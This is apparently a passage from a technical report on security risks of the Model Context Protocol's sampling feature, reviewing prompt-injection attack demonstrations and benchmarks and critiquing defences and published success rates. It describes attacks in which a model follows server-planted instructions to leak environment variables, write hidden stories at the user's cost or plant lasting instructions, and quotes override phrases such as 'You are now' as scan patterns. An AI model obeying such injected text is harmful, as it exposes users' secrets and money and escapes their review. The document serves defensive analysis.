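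In a sampling request, as in a prompt template, the server writes both the user and assistant messages. A host can reject assistant messages in a template, but rejecting them in sampling requests would break legitimate servers. Clients SHOULD NOT retain messages between requests, so a server that needs a follow-up answer must send the model's first answer back as an assistant message. A client could keep a hash of each answer it has returned and flag any assistant message that matches none of them.

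As a defence, the client can replace the server's system prompt and tell the model that the request comes from an outside program, but the model may still follow instructions in the messages.

The specification recommends human review both before and after generation. Only the second review can catch private information in the answer, because nobody knows beforehand what the model will write. The client also sends the server the name of the model the user is using.

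### The case for sampling

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024) gave the original reasons for the feature: the client keeps control of which model runs and who may use it, and the server needs no API key. When the summarising server uses sampling, Nadia's code goes to the provider her host already uses, and she pays for the summary. Otherwise, the server's author would need an account with a model provider, and the code would go to a company Nadia had not chosen.

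Microsoft added sampling to its VS Code editor in mid-2025. Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt (2025) announced it in *The Complete MCP Experience*, calling sampling perhaps the "most upvoted" MCP capability. They wrote that servers could use the user's existing model subscription while the user kept control over security, privacy and costs.

The privacy argument holds only for an honest server, because a malicious one received the code when the model called its tool and can send it anywhere. Control over costs depends on the client, because the server decides the length and number of prompts. The server can also request the most expensive model by setting a high priority for intelligence and a low one for cost. The client may choose another, but the security section recommends that clients respect such hints.

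### Other servers' data through includeContext

By default, a sampling request contains only what the server wrote. The server can set `includeContext` to "thisServer" to request context from its own connection, or to "allServers" to request context from every server connected to the host. The client attaches this context to the prompt, according to *CreateMessageRequestParams* in the Model Context Protocol's official Kotlin SDK documentation.

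Nadia's host might also be connected to her email and her company's bug tracker. If the client honours "allServers", it could add text from both to the summarising server's prompt. That prompt might include an instruction to end the answer with a list of the people and projects in the added text. The server would receive this list in the answer, even though it never sees the assembled prompt and the Model Context Protocol overview of November 2025 says that the protocol "intentionally limits server visibility into prompts".

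This is in tension with the design principle that no server should see into another. The specification lets the client ignore the field and cites the risk of sharing sensitive information with a server as a reason to do so. A client can therefore treat every value as "none" and still conform to the specification.

*Sampling With Tools* (SEP-1577; Chafik, 2025) criticised the definition of `includeContext` as ambiguous and suggested that this ambiguity had contributed to the low adoption of sampling. The current definition still does not specify whether "context" means resources, earlier tool results or the whole conversation, so two clients could both support "allServers" and disclose very different amounts of data.

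Following Chafik's proposal, the November 2025 revision discouraged both values and gave them their own capability, `sampling.context`. Servers SHOULD NOT use them unless the client declares that capability. The proposal originally required an error when a server broke this rule, but that line is struck through in the final version. By contrast, the Kotlin documentation says that the client MUST return an error if a request includes tools and the client hasn't declared support for them. A client that receives "allServers" without having declared `sampling.context` therefore doesn't have to reject the request, so its developer has to make sure that it attaches no context.

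### Tool loops since November 2025

Under the June 2025 revision, a sampling request had no fields for tools (Model Context Protocol, *Sampling*, 2025). A server could get the model to use tools only by describing them in the prompt and extracting the model's choices from its text. Chafik's proposal added support for tools in sampling requests, which lets a server run an agentic loop, in which the model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again.

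Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2025), in the November revision, describes the loop as follows:

1. The server sends its messages with a list of tools, such as one that looks up the weather.
2. The client asks the user for approval and passes the request to the model.
3. The model replies with a request to call one or more of the tools.
4. The client shows these calls to the user and returns them to the server.
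5. The server runs the tools, adds the calls and their results to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation in a new sampling request.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the model writes a final answer. The server can force one by forbidding further tool calls.

The server runs the tools, so the loop does not by itself give it access to Nadia's files or email. The tools don't have to match those in the server's public list, so inspecting the list before installation may not reveal them. Hostile instructions in the tools' descriptions or results gain the attacker little, since the server already writes every message in the loop. The greater danger is the length of the loop, which Chafik describes as running "using the client's tokens", the words and parts of words by which providers measure and charge for a model's work.

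Chafik also discusses a possible extension in which the client gives the model tools from other servers during sampling. The user would choose the tools in the approval dialog, and the protocol would not need to change because it already allows clients to do this. But Chafik warns that if a user approved the Gmail tools by mistake, the requesting server would get access to the user's private emails through the model's answers.

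### CyberArk's scenario of June 2025

*Is your AI safe?* (Ashkenazi, 2025), a threat analysis from the identity security company CyberArk, describes such an attack, but with a tool that runs system commands instead of one that reads email. It lists thirteen threats to MCP users and the preconditions for each.

In the sampling scenario, a malicious server sends the model a very long prompt for a story, with an instruction buried in the text to include the computer's environment variables in the plot. Programs read these settings from the operating system, and programmers often keep API keys in them. The user skims the prompt and approves it. The model reads the variables and includes them in the story, and the client sends the story and the secrets in it to the attacker.

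Ashkenazi lists five preconditions. The user is connected to the malicious server, does not read long answers closely, and keeps secrets in environment variables. Another connected server has a tool that can run system commands, and the user has already chosen "Always allow" for that tool.

The scenario also requires the host to let the model use the command tool while it answers the sampling request, since the model cannot read the variables otherwise. The specification of the time neither provided for this nor forbade it. If a host passed only the server's messages to the model, the model would write a story with no secrets in it. Ashkenazi illustrates a poisoned tool with code and screenshots but reports no test of the sampling attack. The analysis therefore shows how several individually plausible habits could combine, but not that any product was vulnerable.

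Ashkenazi's analysis also includes a scenario that exploits consent fatigue. The server requests permission for a harmless action, then for five to ten more, and finally for a destructive one. By then, the user is clicking "Allow" out of habit. The scenario involves tool calls, but it would apply equally to sampling approvals.

Few people could have been exposed to the sampling attack at the time. Ashkenazi notes that most hosts, including Claude Desktop, did not yet support sampling. VS Code had announced its support only four days earlier.

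### Unit 42's three demonstrations

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested sampling attacks on a working product. Blueinfy discussed the study in February 2026. The researchers assumed that the user had already connected a malicious server to a benign host, and did not cover how an attacker would persuade someone to install it.

The researchers built the server from Anthropic's "everything" server, a demonstration program that exercises all the protocol's features. It offered one apparently ordinary tool, `code_summarizer`, which used sampling to have the user's model write a summary. The host was a widely used coding assistant, which the researchers did not name because other assistants might have the same weakness. In each demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a source file, and the server added text to the prompt.

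In the first attack, the server added a request for a fictional story. The model wrote both the summary and the story, but the assistant displayed only the summary. The user paid for about 1,000 extra words without seeing them.

In the second attack, the server had the model include an instruction in its answer. The server returned that answer as the tool's result, so the instruction became part of the main conversation. When the user then asked for suggestions to improve the code, the assistant replied in pirate speak. A real attacker would choose a less noticeable instruction, but this one made it easy to see that the effect lasted beyond the first answer.

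In the third attack, the added text made the model call a tool named `writeFile` and save its response to a file the user had not requested. The response mentioned the file, but in the middle of the summary, where a reader could easily miss it.

Unit 42 cautions that the first result may not extend to other hosts. The assistant summarised the tool's output again before showing it, and this second summary left out the story. A user could have found the story by opening the raw server output, but few people would think to do that. Another host might show the full text or a warning. The attack therefore succeeded partly because of how this host displayed the output. A host that followed the recommendation to present each answer for review would have shown the user the story.

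The third demonstration is weaker than it sounds, because the malicious server supplied `writeFile` itself, and a server running on the user's computer can normally write files without involving a model. The result would matter more if a remote server made the model use a tool from someone else's trusted filesystem server. Unit 42 suggested this variant but did not demonstrate it. The description also doesn't make clear whether the model called the tool while answering the sampling request or later, after the summary had reached the main conversation. Withholding tools during sampling could prevent the first case but not the second.

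The study covers one assistant and one server and gives no success rates, so it shows that the attacks can work but not how often they do. Researchers measured rates in controlled experiments in 2026.

### Which of the attacks need sampling

A malicious server can also inject instructions without sampling, by putting them in an ordinary tool result. In another of Ashkenazi's scenarios, a weather server returns the forecast together with an instruction to pass environment variables to one of its tools. This attack targets the same secrets as the sampling scenario. The WhatsApp demonstration put its instructions in tool descriptions instead. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that instructions placed there work before the model has called any tool.

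| Attacker's aim | Route without sampling | What sampling adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a lasting instruction in the conversation | A tool description or tool result | Little, because the text still arrives in a tool result |
| Make the model call another tool | The same | Little, unless the host lends the model other servers' tools during sampling |
| Obtain private data | An injected instruction to send the data through a tool call | The model's answer goes straight to the server, and the client may attach other servers' context |
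| Use the model at the user's expense | An injected instruction to write more in the main conversation | The server can run its own tasks, repeat them and keep the results |

Unit 42's second demonstration probably did not need sampling, because the server could have written the pirate instruction directly into its tool result. Having the model write it first might help the attack if the host trusts its own model's output more than a server's text, but both would arrive in the same tool result, and the host would have no way to tell them apart. A model might also be more likely to follow a sentence phrased in its own style. The study could not test this because it did not try the same instruction in a plain tool result. In 2026, researchers tested whether labelling text with its origin helps.

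The risk to private data is a stronger reason to worry about sampling. An attacker who relies on an ordinary tool result has to make the model pass the data to a second tool, and the host may show that call to the user. With sampling, the client normally returns the model's answer to the server, so the attacker doesn't need a second call. However, if the client adds no context and gives the model no tools, the model has no private data except what the server sent it.

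Sampling most clearly adds the ability for an attacker to use the user's model. An injected instruction can make the assistant produce extra text, but that text appears in the user's conversation. With sampling, a server could have Nadia's model translate documents for the attacker's other customers and keep the translations. Unit 42 warns of such "external workloads", though its demonstration used a story with no practical value.

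### What a long tool loop costs

At an assumed price of $15 per million output tokens, an unwanted 1,000-word story (about 1,300 tokens) costs about two cents. A tool loop can cost much more because the server resends the whole conversation in every round, and the provider charges for reading it again.

Suppose the first prompt is 2,000 tokens long, including the tool definitions. Each round adds 1,500 tokens, made up of the model's reply and the tool's result. Nobody shortens the conversation, and the provider gives no discount for repeated text. The prompt in round *k* is then 2,000 + 1,500(*k* − 1) tokens long, and the total input over *n* rounds is:

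2,000*n* + 1,500*n*(*n* − 1)/2

For 20 rounds, the first term is 40,000 and the second is 285,000, which makes 325,000 tokens.

| Rounds | Tokens in the last prompt | Total input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 15,500 | 87,500 |
| 20 | 30,500 | 325,000 |
| 40 | 60,500 | 1,250,000 |

Going from 20 to 40 rounds nearly quadruples the total, because the second term grows with the square of the number of rounds.

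At an assumed $3 per million input tokens, the input for the 20-round loop costs about 98 cents. If the model writes 1,000 of the 1,500 tokens added each round, the output costs another 30 cents. Fifty such tool calls in a working day would cost about $64. A user with a fixed subscription would pay nothing extra but reach the usage limit sooner.

Real costs may be lower because many providers charge less for a prompt that begins with the same text as an earlier one. A malicious server could prevent this discount by changing the first few words each time. Chafik deferred guidance on this kind of caching to later proposals. A benign server can also run up a large bill if its loop never reaches an answer, so the limits below are useful even without an attacker.

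### Approval dialogs

The specification's example of a tool loop has two rounds and four reviews, one before and one after each generation. At that rate, Nadia would have to make 40 decisions in the 20-round loop. Few people would read 40 prompts, particularly when each repeats the one before, and Ashkenazi's consent-fatigue scenario relies on users not reading them.

Hosts have an obvious reason to ask users for approval less often. According to VS Code's *May 2025 (version 1.101)* (2025), the editor asked the user to confirm a server's first sampling request. The user now approves each server, and sampling works only during an active turn, according to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*. In Autopilot, the mode for unattended work, the server needs approval in advance.

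A user who approves a server once is judging its author without reviewing the prompts it will send. One-time approval would stop a weather server that has no need for a model, but it would do little against Unit 42's server, because a code summariser has a good reason to request text generation. Restricting sampling to an active turn prevents a server from using the model while Nadia is away.

The editor's older agent system also lets users limit which models a server may use and view a log of its sampling requests. The log could have helped a user who read it notice the hidden story. VS Code's documentation says these controls do not apply to sampling in the newer system, and Microsoft plans to remove the older one in February 2027.

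A more useful dialog might show figures instead of the whole text. Nadia would learn more from "This server has used your model 14 times for this summary" than from a fourteenth copy of the prompt. The client could reserve a full review for the first request, any request that includes other servers' context, and the final answer.

An unwanted file write should also trigger the host's usual approval step for tool calls. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three levels of approval. By default, the user confirms any action not already approved. At another level, a second model evaluates each call, and at the third, every call runs without a check by a person or a model.

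### Limits on tokens, requests and rounds

Every sampling request must contain `maxTokens`, which is there "to prevent runaway completions", according to the Kotlin documentation. The server sets this limit, and it applies only to the answer. The protocol has no field to limit the input, which accounts for most of the bill in the cost example. Even a server that isn't malicious may set a high limit. Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building AI programs, defaults to 16,384 tokens, enough for an answer more than ten times as long as Unit 42's story.

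A client can set its own lower limit, since it may generate fewer tokens than the server requested, according to Model Context Protocol's *Class CreateMessageRequestParams*, from the official C# kit. A limit of 500 tokens would have cut most of the hidden story, but it would also cut short a long, legitimate summary.

The specification recommends rate limits and says that both client and server SHOULD limit the number of rounds in loops with tools. A malicious server will ignore that limit, so the client has to keep its own count of every sampling request made during one tool call. If the client relied on the conversation's history to recognise a loop, the server could rewrite the history and appear to start a new one.

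Rate limits slow a loop without shortening it. At ten requests a minute, the 20-round loop would still finish in two minutes. A cap on rounds is better, but a server could still send one enormous prompt. A total token budget for each tool call limits both long loops and large prompts. With a budget of 50,000 input tokens, the loop in the example would stop after seven rounds, when it had used 45,500. A server that summarises whole books would need a larger budget, and the client could ask the user before raising it.

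These limits are among the most reliable defences for sampling because the client can enforce them with simple arithmetic, without guessing the server's intentions. They do not protect data, since a secret API key is only a few dozen characters long and can fit within them.

### Keeping the sampled conversation separate

Unit 42 recommends context isolation, in which the model answers the server without access to the user's conversation. A strict version also leaves out other servers' data and the user's own tools, so the model receives only the server's messages and any tools that came with them.

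Isolation would stop Ashkenazi's sampling attack, because the model could not read the environment variables. It would also block the "allServers" route. The hidden story would still work, because the attacker needs only the model's processing time. The pirate instruction would also still work, because it took effect after the answer had returned to the main conversation.

Isolated sampling can make an honest server safer. Suppose Nadia's file comes from a stranger and contains a comment telling AI assistants to delete her project. If the main model reads the file, it could follow the instruction, since it may have a tool that can delete the project. A separate model call with no tools can at worst return a misleading summary. That summary could repeat the instruction, so the host should still treat it as untrusted text when it reaches the main conversation.

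### Scanning for suspicious patterns

Unit 42 suggests that clients scan requests for signs of injection, such as the phrase "You are now", imitation system messages, invisible characters and text in Base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits). It also suggests scanning the answers for unexpected tool calls and phrases such as "For all future requests". Unit 42 does not report how well these scans work, and the study's publisher sells security products.

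A request to add a short story contains none of these signs. Legitimate sampling requests contain many instructions and often assign the model a role, so some of the patterns would cause false alarms. Invisible characters are a better target because the client can remove them, as it can in a prompt preview, without interpreting the text.

Unit 42 also proposes strict templates that separate the user's content from the server's additions. MCP makes this difficult because the server composes the whole prompt. But the client has the code it passed to the tool, so it could highlight everything else in the request. Nadia would then check a few lines instead of the whole file.

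### Not offering sampling

A host that does not declare sampling avoids the costs and data exposure described here, as long as its client also refuses requests for undeclared features. Many hosts never supported sampling. In a forum post titled *MCP Sampling Support*, a Cursor user asked why the code editor lacked the feature when GitHub Copilot in VS Code had it. The protocol's maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, which gives developers another reason not to add it.

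Some legitimate servers will then lose features, or their developers will have to pay for a model themselves. If the developer pays, Nadia's code would go to a provider the developer chooses, which may reduce the risk to her budget but increase the risk to her privacy. A company with confidential code could be better off allowing an isolated sampling call with a token budget, provided the server runs on the company's own machines and has no other way to send the code out.

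## Controlled experiments on attacks and defences in 2026

Unit 42 showed in 2025 that a malicious server could misuse sampling, but reported no success rates. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reports success rates for attacks that use sampling, attacks that use resources and attacks that spread from one server to another. However, the paper's headline figure and its main claim for its proposed defence do not match its own tables.

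### MCP against direct function calls

Maloyan and Namiot tested whether MCP itself makes prompt injection more likely to succeed. They attacked models that reached their tools through MCP and models that called equivalent functions directly. They kept the tools' behaviour, the hostile text and the prompting the same, and added a delay to the direct calls to match MCP's.

The MCP version used five servers. Four handled files, Git repositories, databases and Slack messages, and the researchers wrote the fifth to exercise unusual parts of the protocol. They placed hostile text in resources, tool results and sampling requests.

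Of the 847 scenarios, 312 came from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing benchmarks of prompt injection against models with tools. Only the other 137, which covered sampling and cross-server attacks, were new. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024, more than a year before the paper appeared in January 2026.

The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the goal.

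| Attack | Direct function calls | MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Attack across servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Injection through sampling | No equivalent | 67.2% | – |
| Overall, as reported | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

In their abstract, Maloyan and Namiot summarise these results as an increase of 23–41%, but those figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out the resource row. A range of 17 to 42 points would cover all three comparisons. In relative terms, the rate for resources rose by about half and the rate for cross-server attacks tripled. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) repeats this mistake, describing MCP integrations as "23–41% more susceptible", which most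 readers would take as a relative increase.

The overall figures are also inconsistent with the rows. Any weighting of the attacks that gives an average of 26.4% for direct calls gives at least 53.4% for MCP, not the reported 52.8%. The discrepancy is small, but the separate rows are safer to quote.

The cause of the increase is also unclear. Text from a resource ends up in the model's context with either MCP or direct function calls. Direct function calls also put all their results in one context with no boundary between them, so the lack of isolation between servers can't be the whole reason cross-server attacks did so much better under MCP. The test client may have formatted MCP's text differently. Zhao and colleagues found that packaging alone could determine whether Claude Sonnet 4 followed a malicious template. If formatting caused the increase, hosts could fix much of the problem without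 changing the protocol.

Maloyan and Namiot also compared their MCP results with scores that earlier researchers had published for the same benchmarks, and found a smaller increase of 7 to 15 points. This comparison is weaker because the earlier scores came from other models.

### The sampling result

| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 58.3% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
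| Server obtained private data | 42.1% | 53.8% | 61.2% |
| Effect lasted into later sessions | 31.7% | 38.2% | 44.6% |

Direct function calls have no equivalent of sampling, so these rates have no baseline and are not evidence that sampling makes injection more effective. A fairer test would put the same hostile text in a sampling request and in an ordinary tool result. The rate for manipulated tool results (52.1%) is lower than the rate for sampling (67.2%), but the two were measured in different scenarios.

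A high success rate is also less surprising for sampling than for resources, because the server writes the whole sampling prompt and the model is more or less meant to follow it. The figures for private data matter more. A model can disclose only what it has been given, so the test client presumably added context to the server's messages. Maloyan and Namiot do not say what that context was, or whether anyone could review the requests. A host that isolates sampling, or asks the user to approve each request, could have a much lower rate.

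They also examined the interfaces of three hosts, Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 and the coding assistant Continue 0.9, and reported that none of them marked sampling messages as coming from a server. They do not state whether those versions supported sampling. In June 2025 Ashkenazi listed Claude Desktop among the hosts that did not support it, and a Cursor user complained on the company's forum that the editor lacked it. A host without sampling support has no sampling messages to mark, so the interface test may show nothing about how hosts handle them. For the same reason, the 67.2% cannot be taken as the rate for any of these three products.

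MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, produced a rate of 72.8%, which is easy to confuse with the similar rate for Llama but does not involve sampling. According to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), MCPTox tested 20 agents using 1,312 malicious cases built on 45 real servers. The 72.8% was the highest rate, for OpenAI's o1-mini, not an average.

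### Cross-server attacks and the cost of isolation

Maloyan and Namiot also varied the number of connected servers, with the attacker controlling one of them. They measured the cascade rate, which is the share of attacks that went on to compromise other servers' operations.

| Connected servers | Attack success rate | Cascade rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | – |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
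| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

The direction of this result is plausible even if one doubts the exact numbers, because each extra server brings tools and data that an injected instruction can use, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. Disconnecting servers that a task doesn't need is an easy precaution that users can take without waiting for a change to the protocol.

A system prompt that forbade passing data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks only slightly, from 61.3% to 47.2%. Blocking the flow of data between servers in the host worked better, but it also blocked legitimate work. For example, if a user asks the assistant to read a settings file through one server and then query a database through another, strict isolation prevents the second server from receiving what the first one returned.

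| Data between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Flows freely | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Flows if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never flows | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user reduces the number of ordinary tasks completed by about seven in 100, and strict isolation reduces it by about 32. Few people would accept the larger reduction in a general assistant, but it may be reasonable for a payroll server. A host could isolate that server strictly while letting the others exchange data, but the experiment did not test this combination.

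Real users would probably do worse than the middle row indicates. Maloyan and Namiot assumed that people review each authorisation request carefully, and they warn that habitual clicking would weaken the protection. Even careful users may miss stolen data. Huang and colleagues found that the approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and in Cline, another coding assistant, require horizontal scrolling to show complete values, which can leave the data out of view.

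### AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP, which has four main parts:

- **Signed capabilities:** an outside authority issues each server with a certificate that lists the features it may use.
- **Authenticated messages:** every message carries the server's identity, the time, a number used only once, and a code computed from the message and a secret key. The client can then reject messages that someone has altered or sent again.
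- **Origin tags:** each sampling request names the server it came from, so the host can tell it apart from the user's own words.
- **Isolation:** data moves between servers only if the user agrees.

Companies such as Anthropic and Cursor would run the authorities. Commercial publishers would prove that they control a web domain, and open-source developers that they control a package registry account. The checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the client had stored the certificate, which is too little to notice when a model takes half a second or more to answer.

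| Attack | MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a resource | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool result | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack across servers | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall, as reported | 52.8% | 12.4% |

AttestMCP's reported success rate for cross-server attacks, 8.7%, is identical to the rate under strict isolation. But AttestMCP asks the user by default, and the isolation test gave a rate of 31.7% for that setting. Maloyan and Namiot say the default keeps 87.4% of tasks working and elsewhere credit AttestMCP with the 8.7% rate, but no setting in their isolation results achieves both. A host that adopted the default should expect to stop about half of these attacks, not the reported 86%.

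The overall row again doesn't follow from the others, because any weighting of the four attacks that gives 52.8% without AttestMCP gives at least about 13.8% with it.

Certificates also seem unlikely to stop injected instructions, because a signature proves only who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. The company wiki would send the contractor's hostile paragraph under a valid signature, and a malicious author who owns a domain could get a certificate too. Maloyan and Namiot accept that a certified server can still send malicious content, and attribute most of the remaining successful attacks to hostile text in legitimately retrieved data. That leaves the fall from 47.8% to 18.4% for resources unexplained. The attacking server in the tests may have had no certificate, so that the client refused it before the model saw anything. A determined attacker would get a certificate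 first, and the researchers did not test attempts to get around AttestMCP.

They also measured the four parts only in combination. The fall in sampling attacks from 67.2% to 11.3% might come from the certificates, the origin tags, the isolation or all three. The experiment therefore does not show whether labelling text with its source, which a host can do without signatures, makes a model less likely to obey it.

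Maloyan and Namiot's analysis of sampling starts from a mistake about the protocol. In their example of the opening handshake, the server lists sampling among its own capabilities, and they warn that a server could leave it out and send sampling requests later. Under the specification, the client declares sampling and the server uses it. The danger they describe is real only if a client answers requests for features it never declared. A certificate could still be useful if it added a permission that lets one server use sampling and not another, but hosts can already offer that choice, as VS Code does when it asks the user to approve each server.

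Adoption would be another obstacle. To keep older servers working, AttestMCP begins in a permissive mode that accepts unsigned servers with a warning, so a new malicious server could also go unsigned. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a separate proposal for an MCP security extension, also uses attestation and has a companion SEP, a document that proposes changes to the protocol.

### Hostile files and slash commands on newer models

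Most MCP benchmarks concentrate on tools. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a practical reason for this in *MCPXKIT*: every client supported tools, but some, such as Cursor, did not support resources or prompts. Two benchmarks with results published in 2026 include attacks closely related to resources or prompts, but neither tests sampling, elicitation or roots.

In MCPSecBench, released in August 2025 and revised in February 2026, Yang and colleagues made Cursor obey an imitation of its own slash command. They also asked each host 15 times to process a log file containing hostile instructions.

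| Host | Attack succeeded | Host refused | Technical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| OpenAI with GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Cursor | 4 | 0 | 11 |

The published success rates, 33.3% for Claude Desktop, 0% for OpenAI and 26.7% for Cursor, are low mostly because the tests were broken. In many attempts, the model tried to carry out the instruction but failed because the file path was wrong. Excluding errors, the attack succeeded in five of seven attempts on Claude Desktop and all four on Cursor. The OpenAI result is not evidence that it resisted the attack.

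Yang and colleagues repeated the test with two runtime defences. With Firewalled-Agentic-Networks, designed for AI agents in general, the hostile file never succeeded on any of the three hosts. With MCIP-Guardian, designed for MCP, the file still succeeded in a third of attempts on Claude Desktop. The benchmark measured only attacks, so it does not show how many harmless files either defence would refuse.

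Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *COPEX*. They kept the same client software throughout and changed only the model, which avoided one weakness of testing finished products, where the host's own safeguards affect the result. They ran five variants of each attack, three times each. The table gives success rates for the two attacks closest to resources and prompts.

| Model | Instructions in a file | Overlapping slash command |
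|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 93.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 33.3% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 53.3% | 100% |

The average for hostile files was 53.3%, close to Maloyan and Namiot's 47.8% for resources, but hardly any model was near it. Most either ignored the instructions every time or followed them almost every time. A host's developer therefore learns little from an average over several models and should test the one the host uses. Upgrading to a newer model may not help, since GPT-4.1 resisted every hostile file and the newer GPT-5.5 resisted none.

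The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem because the fifteen trials repeated only five variants, and the researchers used a setting that minimises variation in a model's answers. That makes the trials closer to five separate tests than to fifteen. An attacker could also keep rewording the instruction until one version worked, which tests of fixed variants don't capture.

Models did worse with slash commands than with files. Even Claude Opus 4.7, which resisted all the hostile files, failed in nine of 15 trials when a command conflicted with a server's tool. A model may reasonably trust a command more when the user seems to have chosen it. This supports the case for having hosts, rather than models, resolve name conflicts.

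### How filters performed

Birhan and colleagues also tested two scanners, both of which use a small language model that outputs "allow" or "block". One checks the user's request. The other checks tool descriptions when a server registers them, and tool results before they reach the main model. Across four models and eight kinds of attack, the average attack success rate was 80.6% with no scanner, 50.6% with only the request scanner, 53.8% with only the tool scanner and 41.2% with both.

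Those eight attacks did not include hostile files or overlapping commands, so the improvement may not carry over to resources and prompts. The second scanner would also miss a resource that the host reads directly, unless the developer extended it beyond tool results. Each success rate for a given model and attack comes from five trials, and some of these rates are noisy. For example, one attack on GPT-5.5 through altered tool parameters succeeded once in five trials without scanners and three times in five with both.

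A filter's value depends just as much on how often it stops harmless text, which COPEX did not measure. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured this in an audit of their own defence, CASCADE. It compares a text with known attack patterns, then compares its meaning with that of stored examples, and either allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Optionally, a language model reviews doubtful cases. They ran CASCADE on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious, and examined the record of each decision.

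Without the optional model, a single run produced two very different sets of results, depending on whether a referral counts as an alarm:

| | Referrals and blocks count | Only blocks count |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious texts caught | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 11.70% | 1.51% |

CASCADE does not deliver 95% detection and 1.5% false alarms together, although a seller could truthfully advertise either figure. Without the language model, it blocked only 51 texts and sent 3,424 (68.5% of the total) to a person, which is more than any user would read. Adding the language model reduced the share sent to a person to 38.6%, but the model took about 2.5 seconds for each text it reviewed, and the share of harmless texts blocked outright rose to 4.73%.

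The test texts also made the task too easy. To enlarge the collection, the researchers placed about two-thirds of the records inside one of five standard frames, such as an imitation tool call. Four frames contained only malicious texts, and the fifth contained only harmless ones. A rule that looked only at the frame caught 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false alarms. On distinct texts without frames, CASCADE flagged 85.84% of the malicious ones and 21.13% of the harmless ones.

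If a company applied a filter with those rates to 10,000 documents, ten of them hostile, the filter would flag eight or nine of the hostile documents and about 2,100 harmless ones. Staff would soon stop reading the warnings. A filter for sampling requests or prompt templates would have the same problem, because these consist largely of legitimate instructions.

A CASCADE component meant to catch secrets in a host's replies ran on the incoming text by mistake and blocked 23 harmless texts, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. The audit corrects the researchers' statement in an earlier preprint that this component flagged nothing.

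Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş review six published systems, including one by Jamshidi and colleagues that combines signed tool descriptions, checks by a language model and simple rules. With all three switched on, 21.6% of harmless requests triggered false alarms, and the share of tasks completed fell from 93.5% to 78.4%.

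## The July 2026 revision and the deprecation of sampling and roots

The defences in the 2026 experiments left the protocol unchanged, but on 28 July 2026 its maintainers revised it. Servers can no longer send requests to clients on their own initiative. The maintainers also deprecated sampling and roots, advising developers to stop building on them. Both changes reduce some risks, although the maintainers made them mainly because of cost and complexity.

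### Why the maintainers ended requests from servers

Under the 2025 revisions, a server that needed an answer halfway through a tool call sent its own request to the client and kept the call open. This works well for a single program on one computer, but a large web service runs many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which passes each incoming message to any available copy. Copy A might send the user a question and copy B might receive the answer, while A keeps waiting.

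Mark Roth and Caitie McCaffrey described this problem in SEP-2322, the Model Context Protocol proposal for multi round-trip requests. Operators had to either connect the copies through shared storage or route all of a user's messages to the same copy, and both solutions were costly. Copy A also had to stay in memory until the user answered, which could take months. Roth and McCaffrey wrote that, for many remote servers, this had kept adoption of elicitation, sampling and roots very low or prevented it.

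### A deletion in two requests

Suppose Omar's company keeps its documents on a web server that supports MCP, and he asks his assistant to delete three old reports. Under the Model Context Protocol rules of July 2026, the exchange could go as follows:

1. The client sends request 1, a `tools/call` for a tool named `delete_files`, with the three file names as arguments.
2. The server checks that Omar may delete the files. It returns a result of type `input_required`, which contains the question "Delete 3 files?" in a field called `inputRequests`. A second field, `requestState`, holds the server's notes on where it stopped. Request 1 is now over.
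3. The client shows Omar the question, and he agrees.
4. The client sends request 2, which repeats the tool name and file names and adds Omar's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`.
5. Any copy of the server can read the notes and the answer, delete the files and return a result of type `complete`.

A single result can contain several requests. Körbächer points out that a server can request confirmation from the user and text from the model together. It can also return `requestState` without any request, which lets an overloaded server instance pass its unfinished work to another.

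### Questions that arrive without a call

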